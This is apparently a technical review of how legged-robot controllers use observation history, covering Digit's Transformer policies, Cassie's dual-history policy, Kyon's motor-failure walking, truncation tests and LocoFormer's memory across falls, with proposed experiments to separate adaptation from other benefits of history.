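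With only ten runs, a controller that succeeds every time could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The bigger problem is that the two controllers differ in almost everything, including how they were made and which disturbances their designers prepared them for, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of history.

### Recovery after a foot catches on a step

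Digit cannot see a step, so it finds one by hitting it with its foot. After the collision, the robot lifted its legs higher and faster on later attempts and got over the step. The first version of the controller made this correction on the second attempt. The researchers had not trained it on steps, and they conclude that it detects the trapped foot from its history of observations and actions.

The window is very short for remembering a collision from one attempt to the next, although the change between attempts does look like memory. If Digit takes half a second per step, the leg that hit the obstacle swings again a full second later, when the collision has been out of the window for 0.68 seconds. A Transformer with a fixed window has nowhere else to store it.

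The robot may retry sooner, while the collision is still in the window. Otherwise, something has to carry the collision's effect forward. The body can do this. After a collision, the trunk has slowed and the leg lags behind the clock signal, and a policy that responds to this state by stepping higher doesn't need a record of the cause. The policy's own actions can also do it, because they are part of its input. One unusually high step fills the window with unusual commands, which may prompt another high step after the collision has left the window.

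A simulation could distinguish between these explanations by removing the step as soon as Digit hits it. If Digit soon regained its normal speed and posture but still lifted the leg high on the next swing, posture could not be the reason.

The step may also have been partly familiar to the policy. Toes can catch on the bumps of a rough plane, so the policy's inputs during a collision with the step may have resembled inputs from training. Learning to free a foot from a bump would also cover part of the recovery. It is still a good result for a controller that had never encountered a step.

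### What the ablations say about memory

Radosavovic and colleagues ran an ablation, replacing the Transformer with other networks to measure the effect. They tuned each network separately, then trained them all in the same way. The three replacements were a multilayer perceptron, which has no special machinery for sequences, an LSTM, and a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the history. In 30 trials across the three terrains used for the comparison with the maker's controller, the Transformer had the highest success rate by a considerable margin.

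With 30 trials, a success rate near 50% has an uncertainty of about 18 percentage points either way. That interval doesn't include how much the result would change if the group retrained the same network. The LSTM and the convolutional network also read history, so a lack of memory cannot explain their worse performance. The result concerns which network learns best under this training method, and it may not last. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a newer controller for Digit, an LSTM with fewer than one million parameters, which keeps the robot balanced while it walks and picks up heavy objects.

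The ablation of context length tests adaptation from history more directly. The group commanded Digit to walk at 1 m/s over two slopes, with random starting positions and headings, and measured its average speed over 20 trials. Longer context windows gave better results on both slopes. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026), which trains a humanoid to imitate recorded movements, also finds that more history helps, with improvement still visible at 64 frames.

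A longer window can help by reducing the effect of sensor noise, whatever the terrain. During training, the simulator added random noise to every joint angle, with a standard deviation of 0.175 rad (ten degrees, nearly twice the angle of the steepest training slope). A single reading therefore gave a poor estimate of the legs' position. If the noise was independent from step to step, combining 16 readings could reduce the error to about 2.5 degrees, at least for a joint whose motion the network could predict. History would therefore have been very useful to the network even if the friction, masses and slope had never changed.

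This makes it quite likely that the Transformer uses its whole window, but it may not use it to adapt. A policy that averages out noise and treats every floor alike would also walk better with more history. To distinguish the two, the group could have repeated the ablation in a simulator with no sensor noise, first with constant hidden parameters and then with varying ones. The extra benefit of a long window when the parameters vary would be a fair measure of adaptation.

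### Walking as next-token prediction

Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction*, trained a controller for Digit much as engineers train language models. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Their Transformer learns to predict the next observation and action in a recording of walking. The loss is the average squared error of the predictions:

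L = (1/K) · Σ (t̂ₖ − tₖ)², summed over all K tokens

Here tₖ is the recorded token and t̂ₖ is the predicted one. On the robot, the network's predicted action becomes the command. The controller then discards the predicted next observation and uses the real one from the robot.

The recordings came from four sources. The earlier Digit controller provided 10,000 ten-second simulated walks with actions, about 28 hours in total. The maker's controller provided another 20,000 walks without usable actions, because it outputs torques instead of joint angles. The group also used about 1,000 motion-capture recordings of people and human movements reconstructed from YouTube videos, converting both to Digit's proportions. Where a recording lacked usable actions, they inserted a learned placeholder and left those predictions out of the loss.

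Using the resulting controller, Digit walked around San Francisco for a week on concrete, asphalt, tiles and dirt. In simulation, the controller followed commanded paths more accurately than the reinforcement-learned controller whose walks it had learned from. Digit could also walk backward at up to 0.5 m/s, although none of the training recordings with actions contained backward commands. The recordings of the maker's controller, which lacked actions, did include backward walking, so the training data showed how the body moves backward but not which actions produce that motion.

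Walking backward on request is generalization to a new command, which the robot receives directly, rather than adaptation to a hidden parameter. Radosavovic and colleagues' evidence for adaptation again comes from varying the length of the window. They tried 16, 32 and 48 steps, found that longer windows gave lower tracking error, and took this to suggest that the controller performs a form of in-context adaptation.

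That inference is weaker here than in the earlier study, because the recordings gave the network little to adapt to. The 10,000 walks with actions were all on flat ground without domain randomization, so the masses, friction and motors were the same in every one. One set from the maker's controller varied the leg length, foot clearance and bounciness of the floor, but contained no actions. The earlier controller may have adapted to its surroundings, and a network that imitates it could inherit some of that skill, but the recordings show only how it responded to one simulated robot on one floor.

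The test did not vary the ground either. Each trial started from rest in a simulator and lasted ten seconds, with a constant command to walk forward and turn at a set rate. A longer history could reduce the tracking error by improving the estimate of the robot's speed or the prediction of its gait. It might also have helped the network adjust to differences between the simulator that produced the recordings and the one used for the test, which would be real adaptation. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

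### From flat ground to hiking trails

In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024), Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues combined prediction and reinforcement learning. They first trained a Transformer to predict flat-ground recordings. The resulting network could walk, but it could not climb steep slopes and was not very robust to pushes or large changes in the ground. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on uneven terrain for 2,000 rounds, with 2,048 simulated robots taking 24 steps each in each round. This training took about a day and about 100 million steps, at most a tenth of the number the 2023 controller needed.

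The new training terrain covered much more than the old:

| Terrain | 2023 training | 2024 training |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Yes | 12.5% of worlds |
| Rough | Yes | 12.5%, heights varying by up to 2.5 cm either way |
| Slopes | Smooth, up to 10% grade | 25%, smooth or rough, 2 to 20% grade |
| Discrete obstacles | None | 25%, 0.5 to 5 cm high |
| Hills | None | 25% |
| Soft or loose ground | None | None |

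Because training now included discrete obstacles, the controller's recovery from a caught foot is no longer evidence that it can handle something new.

Over about two weeks in May 2024, the group took Digit on five hikes near Berkeley, totaling 4.3 miles (6.9 km). The trails had loose rock, ruts, mud, high grass and standing water, and Digit completed all five. It also walked up and down San Francisco streets with a 31% grade, or about 17 degrees. This is well above the 20% limit of the training slopes, though the simulated hills may have contained steeper patches. Radosavovic and colleagues describe the routes in detail but don't report how many times Digit stumbled or a person had to step in.

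They also compared the trail controller with the 2023 controller in simulation, repeating each trial 256 times, enough to measure a success rate to within about six percentage points. The two were about equal downhill. The trail controller did better on discrete obstacles and had its largest lead uphill. As the terrain became harder, the 2023 controller's success rate fell sharply, while the trail controller's declined gradually. The trail controller also had more regular strides on rough ground and used less energy walking uphill with up to 20 kg of added mass.

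The two networks have the same architecture and the same 0.32-second window of history, so the trail controller's improvement must come from what training put into its weights. A controller's ability to adapt from history therefore depends on its training. Both controllers had joint readings from steep uphill slopes, but the one trained only on gentle slopes mostly could not climb them. The pre-trained network, with the same architecture and window, handled downhill and rough ground reasonably well but did much worse than the fully trained version on obstacles, uphill slopes and slippery floors.

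The trail controller had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained in MuJoCo, the simulator the group used for the tests, while the older controller had trained in Isaac Gym, another simulator. Some of the gap may come from this difference, although that would not easily explain why the two did equally well downhill.

### The same hip motion on sand, with more torque

Radosavovic and colleagues tested adaptation by recording Digit's hip while it walked on a firm, flat trail and on flat sand. The hip moved through the same positions in each gait cycle on both surfaces, but its motor supplied more torque on sand. They conclude that the controller uses its history of desired and achieved states to adapt within a very short time.

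We can check the first part of this reasoning with the PD controller's formula, τ = Kp · (q* − q) − Kd · q̇. If the angle q and the speed q̇ are the same on both surfaces but the torque τ is larger on sand, then at least one of the target angle q*, the stiffness Kp and the damping Kd must differ, and the network sets all three.

If the hip is still at an angle of 0.30 rad and the stiffness is 200 N·m/rad, a torque of 20 N·m on the trail requires a target of 0.40 rad. To get 30 N·m on sand at the same angle, the network has to change its command, either by moving the target to 0.45 rad or by raising the stiffness to 300 N·m/rad. The PD controller cannot supply the extra torque on its own, because with the same commands it gives more torque only when the joint lags further behind the target.

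If the target stays fixed, the hip must sit further from it to produce more torque, and how much further depends on the stiffness. With the target at 0.40 rad and a stiffness of 200 N·m/rad, a torque of 30 N·m requires the hip to sit at 0.25 rad, 2.9 degrees from where it was on the trail. At a stiffness of 1,000 N·m/rad, an extra 10 N·m requires a shift of only 0.6 degrees, which would be hard to notice in a plot of a whole gait cycle. The conclusion that the commands changed therefore depends on how closely the two curves match. The group could have avoided this problem by plotting the commands, which the controller produces 50 times a second.

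Even if the commands did change, the change might not require memory. Digit has many sensors, and on sand the foot sinks, the ankle bends differently and the trunk may slow down or tilt. A policy without history could respond to any of these by pushing harder, even when the hip is exactly where it would be on the trail. Memory would be necessary if Digit had a single joint and sensed only its angle and speed, because a policy without history always gives the same command for the same observation.

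A policy that also sees its last action can do more. The sagging joint from the beginning of this reference shows how. The joint has a stiffness of 200 N·m/rad and carries 10 N·m, so it rests 0.05 rad below its target. Suppose the desired angle is 0.40 rad and the policy follows one fixed rule at every step:

new target = last target + ½ · (0.40 − measured angle)

With a target of 0.40 rad, the joint settles at 0.35, so the rule raises the target to 0.425. The joint then settles at 0.375, and the next target is 0.4375. If the joint has time to settle, the error halves at every step, and after five corrections, or a tenth of a second, it is less than 0.002 rad. The joint is then in almost the same position as without the load, but with 10 N·m more torque. The group found this pattern on sand.

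This rule is called integral control. It doesn't need a window of 16 steps, because the last target already includes all the earlier corrections. It also never identifies the load. With 30 N·m on the joint instead of 10, the same rule raises the target to about 0.55 rad, whether or not training included such a load. A walking hip is more complicated because the desired angle keeps changing, but the policy could use Digit's clock signal to work out roughly where the leg should be.

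Every token in Digit's window contains the previous action and the current observation, so the network could implement something like this rule from its newest token alone. This would still be in-context adaptation under a broad definition, since the previous action is part of the input history. The sand result is compatible with both this mechanism and a much more complex one, in which the Transformer uses the full third of a second of history to infer that the robot is on sand and select a suitable gait.

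The group trained only on rigid terrain, but sand may have been less unfamiliar to the controller than that suggests. They randomized a "time constant", scaled by factors from 0.2 to 5, and a "damping ratio", scaled by 0.3 to 2. In MuJoCo, parameters with these names control how quickly and how springily a contact pushes back. If the group applied them to the contact between foot and ground, some of the training worlds had a slightly soft floor. Real sand would still be a new kind of ground, because it also shifts and stays dented.

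### Gaits and activations that differ by terrain

Digit also changes its gait on slopes. In the 2023 study, it walked normally on a flat section, took small steps down a slope, and returned to its normal gait when the ground levelled out. In the trail study, the hip and knee moved differently on flat ground, uphill and downhill. Nobody programmed these changes, which the group calls emergent.

But a slope is barely a hidden parameter for a robot with precise joint sensors. When a foot is flat on the ground, the leg joint angles and the direction of gravity together give the tilt of the surface. Both are in the current observation, so a memoryless policy could use them to shorten its steps. Sensor noise in the training simulator would have made history useful for measuring the slope, but the real robot's response doesn't show that it used anything beyond the current observation.

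The group also examined the network's activations. In the 2023 study, some neurons were more active on flat ground than on the downward slope. For the trail controller, the group recorded the activations of the last hidden layer while the robot walked on six terrains, then plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours close. The points formed six clear clusters, one for each terrain. The network had received no terrain labels during training, and Radosavovic and colleagues describe the clusters as terrain representations that emerged as a by-product of learning to walk.

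The network carries information that distinguishes the recordings, but so do its inputs. Sand, slopes and rough ground each produce different joint angles and trunk movements, so almost any network that processes these will have different activations on each terrain, including a memoryless one and possibly even one with random weights. A t-SNE map of the raw observations would show how much of the clustering is already present in the inputs.

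Using the last layer adds to the problem. The network computes its action from this layer, so if the robot moves differently on two terrains, for whatever reason, the activations have to differ too, and the clusters may just reflect the different gaits.

They may even reflect the individual recordings. Successive time steps of one walk resemble each other, and t-SNE keeps similar points together. If each of the six terrains was recorded in a single walk, differences in commanded speed or battery charge between walks could contribute to the separation. Comparing two separate walks on the same kind of ground would be a simple way to check. If their points mixed, the case for terrain as the cause would be much stronger.

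If the clusters survived all these checks, the network would have a representation of terrain, but we still wouldn't know whether it uses that representation. The probes of the robot hand's memory had the same limitation. To test whether Digit's network uses its terrain representation, the group could shift the activations of a robot on sand toward the trail cluster in an earlier layer and see whether the extra torque disappears.

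### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Radosavovic and colleagues write that they wanted the trail controller to adapt to its context rather than use a robust policy that acts the same way in every environment. None of the Digit studies reports the tests that would show most directly whether it adapts this way.

The simplest test would be the history swap proposed earlier. One could keep the newest token from a walk on sand and replace the 15 older ones with tokens recorded on the trail at the same point in the gait. This needs only stored recordings, so it requires no new training and puts no robot at risk. If the extra hip torque shrinks, the controller was using its older history to deal with the sand. If the commands barely change, the newest token was enough.

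The original network may use its older history simply because it is available, and another network might manage without it. Training a second Transformer in the same way, but with a window of one token, would test this. If it walked equally well on sand, on the trails and over steps, a third of a second of history would not be necessary for walking on any of this terrain. The ablation of window length in the 2023 study comes closest to this test, but it measured speed on slopes, where the current joint angles already contain much of the information the policy needs.

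The group could also have changed the ground in the middle of a walk, much as the robot hand's designers changed the dynamics in the middle of a trial. If Digit adapts by using only the history in its window, its commands should settle soon after 0.32 seconds, plus the time its body needs to regain its rhythm. An adjustment that kept improving for several seconds would have to rely on earlier information carried forward by the robot's posture or its own past actions.

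## How much history walking controllers use

Digit's controllers read about a third of a second of history and did better with longer windows than with shorter ones. Results from two other robots seem to conflict on how much a longer history helps. The biped Cassie walked, ran and jumped best with a controller that reads two seconds of history. The quadruped Kyon, walking with a dead motor, improved a lot when its history grew from one time step to two, but very little when it grew further.

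### Two seconds of history on Cassie

Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, trained policies for the bipedal robot Cassie using what they call a dual history. The policy sets target angles for ten motors 33 times a second. A small convolutional network compresses the long history, which contains the last 66 pairs of observations and actions, or two seconds. The short history contains the last four steps, about a tenth of a second, and goes straight to the main network.

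They compared the dual-history policy with seven alternatives, training all eight separately for walking, running and jumping with three random seeds each, which made 72 policies. In simulation with randomized dynamics, the dual-history policy earned about as much reward as an expert that received the hidden parameters. A policy with only the long path did no better than one with only the short path, and often did worse. A policy that kept both paths but left out past actions was no better than short history alone. This fits the example of the sagging joint, where the angle the joint reached is of little use without the target it was sent.

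It is odd that the long-only policy, with two seconds of history, did worse than the short-only policy, with a tenth of a second. The long window contains the short one, so the network or the training must have limited the long-only policy's performance. The long window has 66 time steps, each with 26 sensor-based numbers and 10 actions, for a total of 2,376 numbers. With the layer sizes that Li and colleagues give, the filters reduce these to 144. They argue that this compression blurs the most recent events, which matter most for balance, and that the short path restores them. In their account, the long history helps identify the robot's dynamics and estimate its state, while the short history provides immediate feedback and smooths out jitter in the long path's estimates.

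An even longer window can also reduce reward. For running at one fixed speed, reward rose as Li and colleagues lengthened the long path's history from one second to two and then three, but fell at four. The four-second history contains everything in the three-second one, so it must have been harder to learn from.

A policy given a long history may not use it. Li and colleagues tried RMA's two-phase method with two seconds of history, and the policy failed to learn to run. Retraining the main network afterwards raised the reward only to the level of the short-history policy.

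Recurrent networks gave mixed results. On a simpler walking task, an LSTM gained nothing from adding the short path and earned less reward than a convolutional network with both paths, even though the training settings had been chosen for the LSTM. With the same settings, an LSTM failed to learn jumping. Li and colleagues suspect that it relied mostly on recent steps but do not rule out that other settings would work.

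In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), the value of recurrence depended on the training objective. On the basic walking task, a feed-forward policy's energy use per distance was within 3 to 7% of an LSTM's. When training also rewarded movements that resembled recorded motion, the feed-forward policy got stuck in more than 85% of tests, compared with fewer than 20% for the LSTM after the same number of training updates.

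### Whether Cassie uses the two seconds to adapt

Li and colleagues tested the finished running policy in simulation, changing one property of the robot or ground at a time. They made every link 30% heavier, lowered the friction coefficient to 0.5, or raised the motor gains by 40%, beyond the 30% covered in training. Each change clearly altered the long path's output, but the running speed stayed about as accurate as before. Sensor noise at twice the training maximum barely affected that output, so the filters do not pass on every change in their input.

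Like the probes of the robot hand's memory, this result shows that the information is present, but not that the policy needs it. Li and colleagues did not test the short-history policy under the same changes, and it might also have kept its speed.

Their test on the real robot is more informative. They commanded Cassie to walk in place for ten seconds, using three separately trained policies of each type. In simulation, with the robot's standard parameters, nearly all types did about equally well. On the real Cassie, whose exact parameters were unknown, the dual-history policies drifted least, while those with only a short history, only a long history or no past actions drifted noticeably to the left. We would expect this if the dual-history policies were inferring something about the real robot. But those policies had also received more reward in training, and a generally better policy might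 drift less without inferring anything.

Cassie's recoveries depend on the variety of movements in training as well as on history. In simulation, a policy trained only to walk forward fell when a steady force of 22 N pulled it sideways. Another policy, trained on many walking commands but without pushes, stayed upright by walking in the direction of the pull. Both policies received two seconds of history, so the difference came from their training.

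### Two time steps on Kyon

In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained the 68 kg quadruped Kyon to keep walking after one of its 12 motors loses power. The policy runs 50 times a second. An encoder summarizes recent observations, and training pushes this summary toward one computed from privileged information, such as joint speeds, foot contacts and which motor has failed.

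Gravina and colleagues trained policies with histories of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 observations, where 1 means the current observation alone, and averaged the results over five training runs. Both the reward and the match between the two summaries improved most from one observation to two, and only marginally with more. The researchers conclude that for this task, the change over a single time step is enough to infer the privileged summary. They chose three observations as a compromise.

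Seven observations cover only 0.14 seconds, which is less than a fifth of a cycle of Kyon's default gait and about as long as the history Li and colleagues call short. Gravina and colleagues therefore did not test whether two seconds of history would help Kyon, and Li and colleagues did not test whether Cassie's short path could be cut from four steps to two. Both findings could hold for the same robot if its performance rose steeply with the second observation, leveled off for a tenth of a second, and rose again once the window covered a whole stride or more. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a Transformer with a much longer memory, which can reach back about 18 seconds.

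### Reasons the two robots might need different histories

The studies differ in much more than the length of the window:

| | Cassie | Kyon |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Walking, running, jumping | Walking with a dead motor |
| Joint speeds in each observation | Yes | No |
| Terrain heights in the input | No | Yes |
| Longest history tested | 4 s | 0.14 s |
| Link masses in training | 50 to 150% of normal | 80 to 120% of normal |
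| Friction coefficient in training | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Network that reads the history | Convolutional | Feed-forward |

Joint speeds probably explain much of Kyon's gain from the second observation. Kyon's policy receives joint angles but not speeds, which it can estimate from two angles 20 milliseconds apart. Cassie's policy receives the speeds in every observation, so it doesn't need history to estimate them. Kyon's training also emphasizes speeds, since 30 of the 61 privileged numbers behind the summary are velocities. Another 12 record which motors work. None gives the friction or the masses, so little in the training directly teaches the encoder to infer them.

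A dead motor is also easy to notice. Each of Kyon's observations includes the last action and how far each joint is from its target. Suppose a knee is 0.4 rad from its target while the leg is in the air. With Kyon's stiffness of 300 N·m/rad, the PD controller commands 300 × 0.4 = 120 N·m, and a healthy knee would swing quickly toward the target. If the next reading shows that the knee hasn't moved, the motor has probably failed. The policy doesn't need to remember this, because a dead motor keeps producing large errors in later observations.

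The speed estimate can be crude. During training, the simulator added noise of up to 0.05 rad to the joint angles. If the noise is independent from step to step, a speed computed from two readings has a typical error of about 2 rad/s. Seven readings could reduce this to about 0.3 rad/s for a joint moving steadily. Since the reward hardly improved with seven readings, imprecise speeds probably did not limit the policy.

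There is more reason to use a longer history for Cassie's task. The robot's legs contain springs whose deflection the policy does not observe, and training varied the delay between policy and motors by up to 25 milliseconds. When Cassie jumps to a target, it has no sensor for its position in the room, and its longest flight lasted 0.58 seconds. By the time it lands, a two-second history still includes the take-off, but a history of a tenth of a second does not.

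Some hidden parameters take longer to identify than others. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, estimates of a quadruped's payload and joint limits became more accurate as the history window grew, up to about 50 time steps. But a more accurate estimate helps a robot walk only if the best gait depends on the parameter being estimated. Kyon's training varied masses and friction over fairly narrow ranges, so one gait may have worked almost equally well across them.

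A longer history might also have helped Kyon if the network had learned to use it. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) reports training feed-forward policies for the Unitree H1 humanoid on 1, 8 or 16 observations. The average return rose from 78 with 1 observation to 99 with 8, but with 16 it was lower and varied strongly between training runs. At a higher learning rate, returns with both 8 and 16 observations levelled off at lower values. Comparing history lengths at a single learning rate may therefore partly measure which length suits that rate.

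The best history length also depends on the measure. For the humanoid controller in *HWC-Loco* (2025), the success rate rose from 95.1% with one observation to 97.4% with 40, but 40 gave the worst score for following the commanded goal and 10 gave the best. Studies of other robots also disagree about whether history helps. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) cites one ablation that favours an LSTM for coping with different dynamics and another in which the best policy used no history.

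### What happens when a trained policy loses its history

Li et al. and Gravina et al. trained a separate policy for each kind or length of history. A truncation test takes less compute because it uses one finished policy, hiding its older observations and measuring how much worse it performs. The drop in performance shows how much that policy relies on history, which may be much more than the task requires.

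Suppose a policy can detect that a gripper is holding a cup either from the current camera image or from the gripper having closed a second earlier. If it learned to use the earlier event, it fails when that event is hidden. A policy trained on single images would have learned to detect the cup in the gripper from the current image.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, ran both tests on simulated robots doing kitchen tasks, such as opening drawers and moving objects between a counter and a sink. Their policies learned from demonstrations and read camera images through a causal Transformer, choosing new actions every 0.2 seconds. The standard policies trained with up to ten time steps, or two seconds. For one model size and amount of data, Yang and colleagues also trained separate policies with one, two and five steps. Averaged over two training seeds, the success rates were:

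| Time steps visible | Trained with ten, then truncated | Trained with this number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9% | 47.2% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 47.7% |
| 5 | 47.6% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 48.3% | 48.3% |

The truncated policy lost about 20 percentage points when it was limited to one step. The policy trained with one step was only one point below the policy trained with ten, a gap no larger than the differences between training seeds. The robots could therefore do these tasks almost as well without history, although the truncation result alone would have made history seem essential. Yang and colleagues tested 50 policies, and truncation to one or two steps reduced the success rate of every one.

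The truncated policies had some training on single-step histories, because training on a ten-step window included a prediction after each step, and a tenth of those predictions used only one observation. But the separately trained one-step policy made ten times as many single-observation predictions, because Yang and colleagues gave every policy the same total number of training predictions. This extra training may explain part of its advantage, along with never having a longer history to rely on.

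Some tasks need a long memory. Yang and colleagues also trained a policy to sort three blocks through a fixed sequence of swaps, in which the current view does not always determine the next swap. The success rate rose from 28% with about 8 seconds of visible history to 95% with about 146 seconds. This was again a truncation test on one trained policy, so it may exaggerate the gain, but the ambiguity of the current view is an independent reason to expect some gain.

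### From kitchen tasks to walking

Walking policies can also rely on history more than the task requires. Switching off the RMA quadruped's history module lowered its success, and training a policy without the module from the start recovered about half of that loss, compared with nearly all of it in the kitchen task.

The recovery is probably smaller in walking, because a robot's joint readings do not directly show friction or an added load, whereas a camera image shows most of what matters for opening a drawer. Each time step in the kitchen also lasts 0.2 seconds, as long as ten of Kyon's, so a one-step policy there is not equivalent to a one-step policy on a legged robot.

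The training method also changes what a short-history policy can learn. A policy trained on demonstrations has to imitate the demonstrator's actions, and a longer history can make it worse at the task. A short-history policy trained by reinforcement learning can instead learn a robust gait and stay upright as often as a long-history policy. Comparisons of walking success rates therefore also need measurements of speed, energy use and gait under each condition.

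Truncation is still useful for finding out whether a particular controller relies on its older observations, as is the history swap suggested for Digit.

### A fair test of history length

To show how much history a walking robot needs, researchers have to train a separate policy for each history length, using several random seeds and the same amount of simulated experience. They also have to tune the learning rate for each length. Otherwise, a long history may look useless only because it is harder to learn from. For Kyon or Cassie, suitable lengths would be one observation, two observations, a tenth of a second, a third of a second and two seconds, so that the longest covers more than one stride.

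Every policy should receive joint speeds directly. If a policy given one observation with speeds does as well as one given two observations without them, Kyon's second observation served mainly to measure speed. A policy that also receives the true hidden parameters would show roughly how much a policy could gain by inferring them.

A two-second history window takes two seconds to fill at the start of each trial. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), policies that estimate hidden parameters from history performed slightly better with shorter windows in most cases. According to the paper, this is probably because policies with longer windows had to act on incomplete histories for longer. Scoring the first few seconds separately would keep this effect from hiding a benefit of longer windows later in the trial.

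The control experiment proposed for Digit's context-length ablation applies here too. Researchers would need to train the whole set of policies twice, once with fixed hidden parameters and once with varied ones, to separate adaptation from other benefits of a longer history, such as tracking the phase of the stride.

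## LocoFormer, whose memory lasts across falls

The walking controllers described so far lose the record of a fall almost at once. Digit's window holds a third of a second and Cassie's two seconds, so little of the fall is left by the time someone has put the robot back on its feet. Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal of Skild AI built LocoFormer, a controller that keeps this record and uses it during the next attempt. One network with fixed weights controls bipeds, quadrupeds and wheeled robots. It receives no description of the body it is controlling, so the body becomes a set of hidden parameters.

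### One policy for 100,000 bodies

The team wrote a program that generates robots at random, and trained the policy on about 100,000 of them. The robots are bipeds, quadrupeds, and wheeled versions of both. The program varies the joints and their order, the masses, the centre of mass, the joint limits and the gains of the PD controller. The program does not copy any commercial robot.

These robots have different numbers of motors, but a network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. *LocoFormer* therefore uses one list of joints, long enough to cover most current legged robots. The policy outputs a target for every joint on the list, and each robot uses only the targets for its own joints. An input for a missing joint presumably stays constant, so a single observation may already show which family a robot belongs to. The robot's masses and motor strength show only in how it moves.

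Such a varied training set strongly favors a policy that uses its history. No single cautious gait works for both a two-legged walker and a four-wheeled robot, so a policy that doesn't adapt to the robot's body earns much less reward.

### Why an early fall can pay off

In ordinary training, an episode is a single trial and a fall only costs reward. LocoFormer's episodes contain several trials with the same body. The memory carries over from one trial to the next, and the objective adds up the reward from all of them:

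J(π) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) · rᵢ,ₜ ]

Here rᵢ,ₜ is the reward at step t of trial i, and Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps in all earlier trials. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. E is the average over bodies, numbers of trials and chance events.

An invented example shows what this changes. Suppose half of all bipeds have ankle motors, and the policy starts with no information about whether its robot has them. A slow gait earns a reward of 10 with ankle motors and 0 without them, because the robot falls. A quick gait earns 0 with them and 10 without. A careful shuffle earns 6 on either body but doesn't reveal whether the robot has ankle motors.

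With one trial, shuffling is best because it earns 6, while trying either gait earns 5 on average. With two trials and a memory that lasts across them, the policy can try the slow gait first. This earns 5 on average, but the result shows which body the policy has, so it can earn 10 in the second trial. The average total is 15, compared with 12 for shuffling twice. If the memory were wiped between trials, trying a gait each time would average 10 in total, and shuffling would again be better.

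The discount factor also affects whether training favours trying a gait. If the second trial has weight w, trying a gait is better when 5 + 10w exceeds 6 + 6w, which requires w above 0.25. Suppose the second trial starts 250 steps after the first. Its weight is 0.78 with γ = 0.999 but only 0.08 with γ = 0.99, so training with the lower γ would favour the shuffle.

For the large training runs, the team set a time budget instead of a number of trials. The robot completes as many trials as fit into a randomly chosen number of seconds, then does one more. Both the trials and the budgets start short and get longer later in training.

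The idea goes back to *RL²* (2016), in which Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a GRU to find a target in random mazes, with two attempts at each maze and a memory that lasted through both. Successful searches took 52 steps on average in the first attempt and 39 in the second. This kind of training doesn't reward exploration directly. The agent has to explore because its reward is added up over several attempts, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. DeepMind later applied the method on a much larger scale with AdA, an agent for simulated 3D puzzles with hidden rules. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA kept improving over as many as 13 attempts at a puzzle, although it never had more than six in training.

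### How the memory reaches back 18 seconds

LocoFormer runs 50 times a second, so 18 seconds of history is about 900 tokens. An ordinary causal Transformer processing them together would score about 400,000 pairs of tokens in every layer. LocoFormer instead uses the architecture of *Transformer-XL* (2019), a language model designed for long texts, which splits the stream of tokens into segments. Each LocoFormer segment covers 128 steps, or 2.56 seconds.

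For each 128-step segment, every layer computes queries only for the current steps, but computes keys and values for both the current steps and the previous segment's 128 steps. The previous segment's keys and values come from stored intermediate results, so the current steps can draw on that segment without the network processing it again. Training does not propagate errors back into the stored results, which saves memory and computation.

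The first layer can read one segment back. So can the second, but what it reads there is the first layer's output, which already contains information from the segment before. Each further layer extends the reach by another 128 steps. With six layers, the last step of a segment can draw on the current segment and six earlier ones:

(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps, and 896 / 50 ≈ 18 seconds

The robot needs an action every 20 milliseconds, so it cannot wait for a segment to fill up. The deployed network therefore processes one step at a time and keeps the keys and values of the latest 2 × 128 − 1 = 255 steps, or about 5 seconds. This is the longest history a step could attend to directly during training. Older steps influence the network only through their effect on the stored keys and values of more recent steps.

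Experiments with AdA suggest that this indirect memory is harder to use. An AdA agent with six layers and 300 stored steps could in theory reach back 1,800 steps, more than five trials of the maximum length. But its score after five trials kept rising as the team stored more steps, up to 700. For LocoFormer, 5 seconds is therefore probably the better guide to what it can easily recall.

Five seconds is enough for one or two failed trials if the robot falls quickly, and the time it spends on the floor need not count toward those five seconds. According to Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), the team places the record of the previous trial directly before the new one, like examples in a language model's prompt.

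### Ten robots that training left out

The team tested LocoFormer in simulation on models of ten real robots, none of which it had trained on. Each robot ran in 1,000 environments with rough ground and stronger randomization than usual. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the robot got toward a randomly placed goal. TRON1, which has its own column below, is a biped without ankle joints.

| Controller | What it has to go on | Ten robots | TRON1 |
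|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, at once | Its history, which starts empty | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 s | The same, plus 5 s of earlier experience | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Short-memory Transformer | 64 steps (1.3 s) and a description of the body | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| GRU | Its memory state | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Specialists | Training on the robot in question | 0.99 | 1.00 |

LocoFormer comes close to the specialists straight away, which is impressive for a policy that had never controlled these bodies. However, this result does not show how much LocoFormer relied on its history, because the policy could adapt within the trial and the comparison includes no memoryless version.

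The rise from 0.96 to 0.98 is more informative, because the weights and robots are the same in both rows and only the earlier experience differs. If the scored run starts from a fresh position, as the final trial does in training, the comparison is in effect the memory reset test that the robot hand's designers used. It also avoids a weakness of that test, since the network was trained on trials that start with an empty memory. A remembered speed or posture would be useless after a restart, so the helpful information must concern something that lasts, such as the body or the ground.

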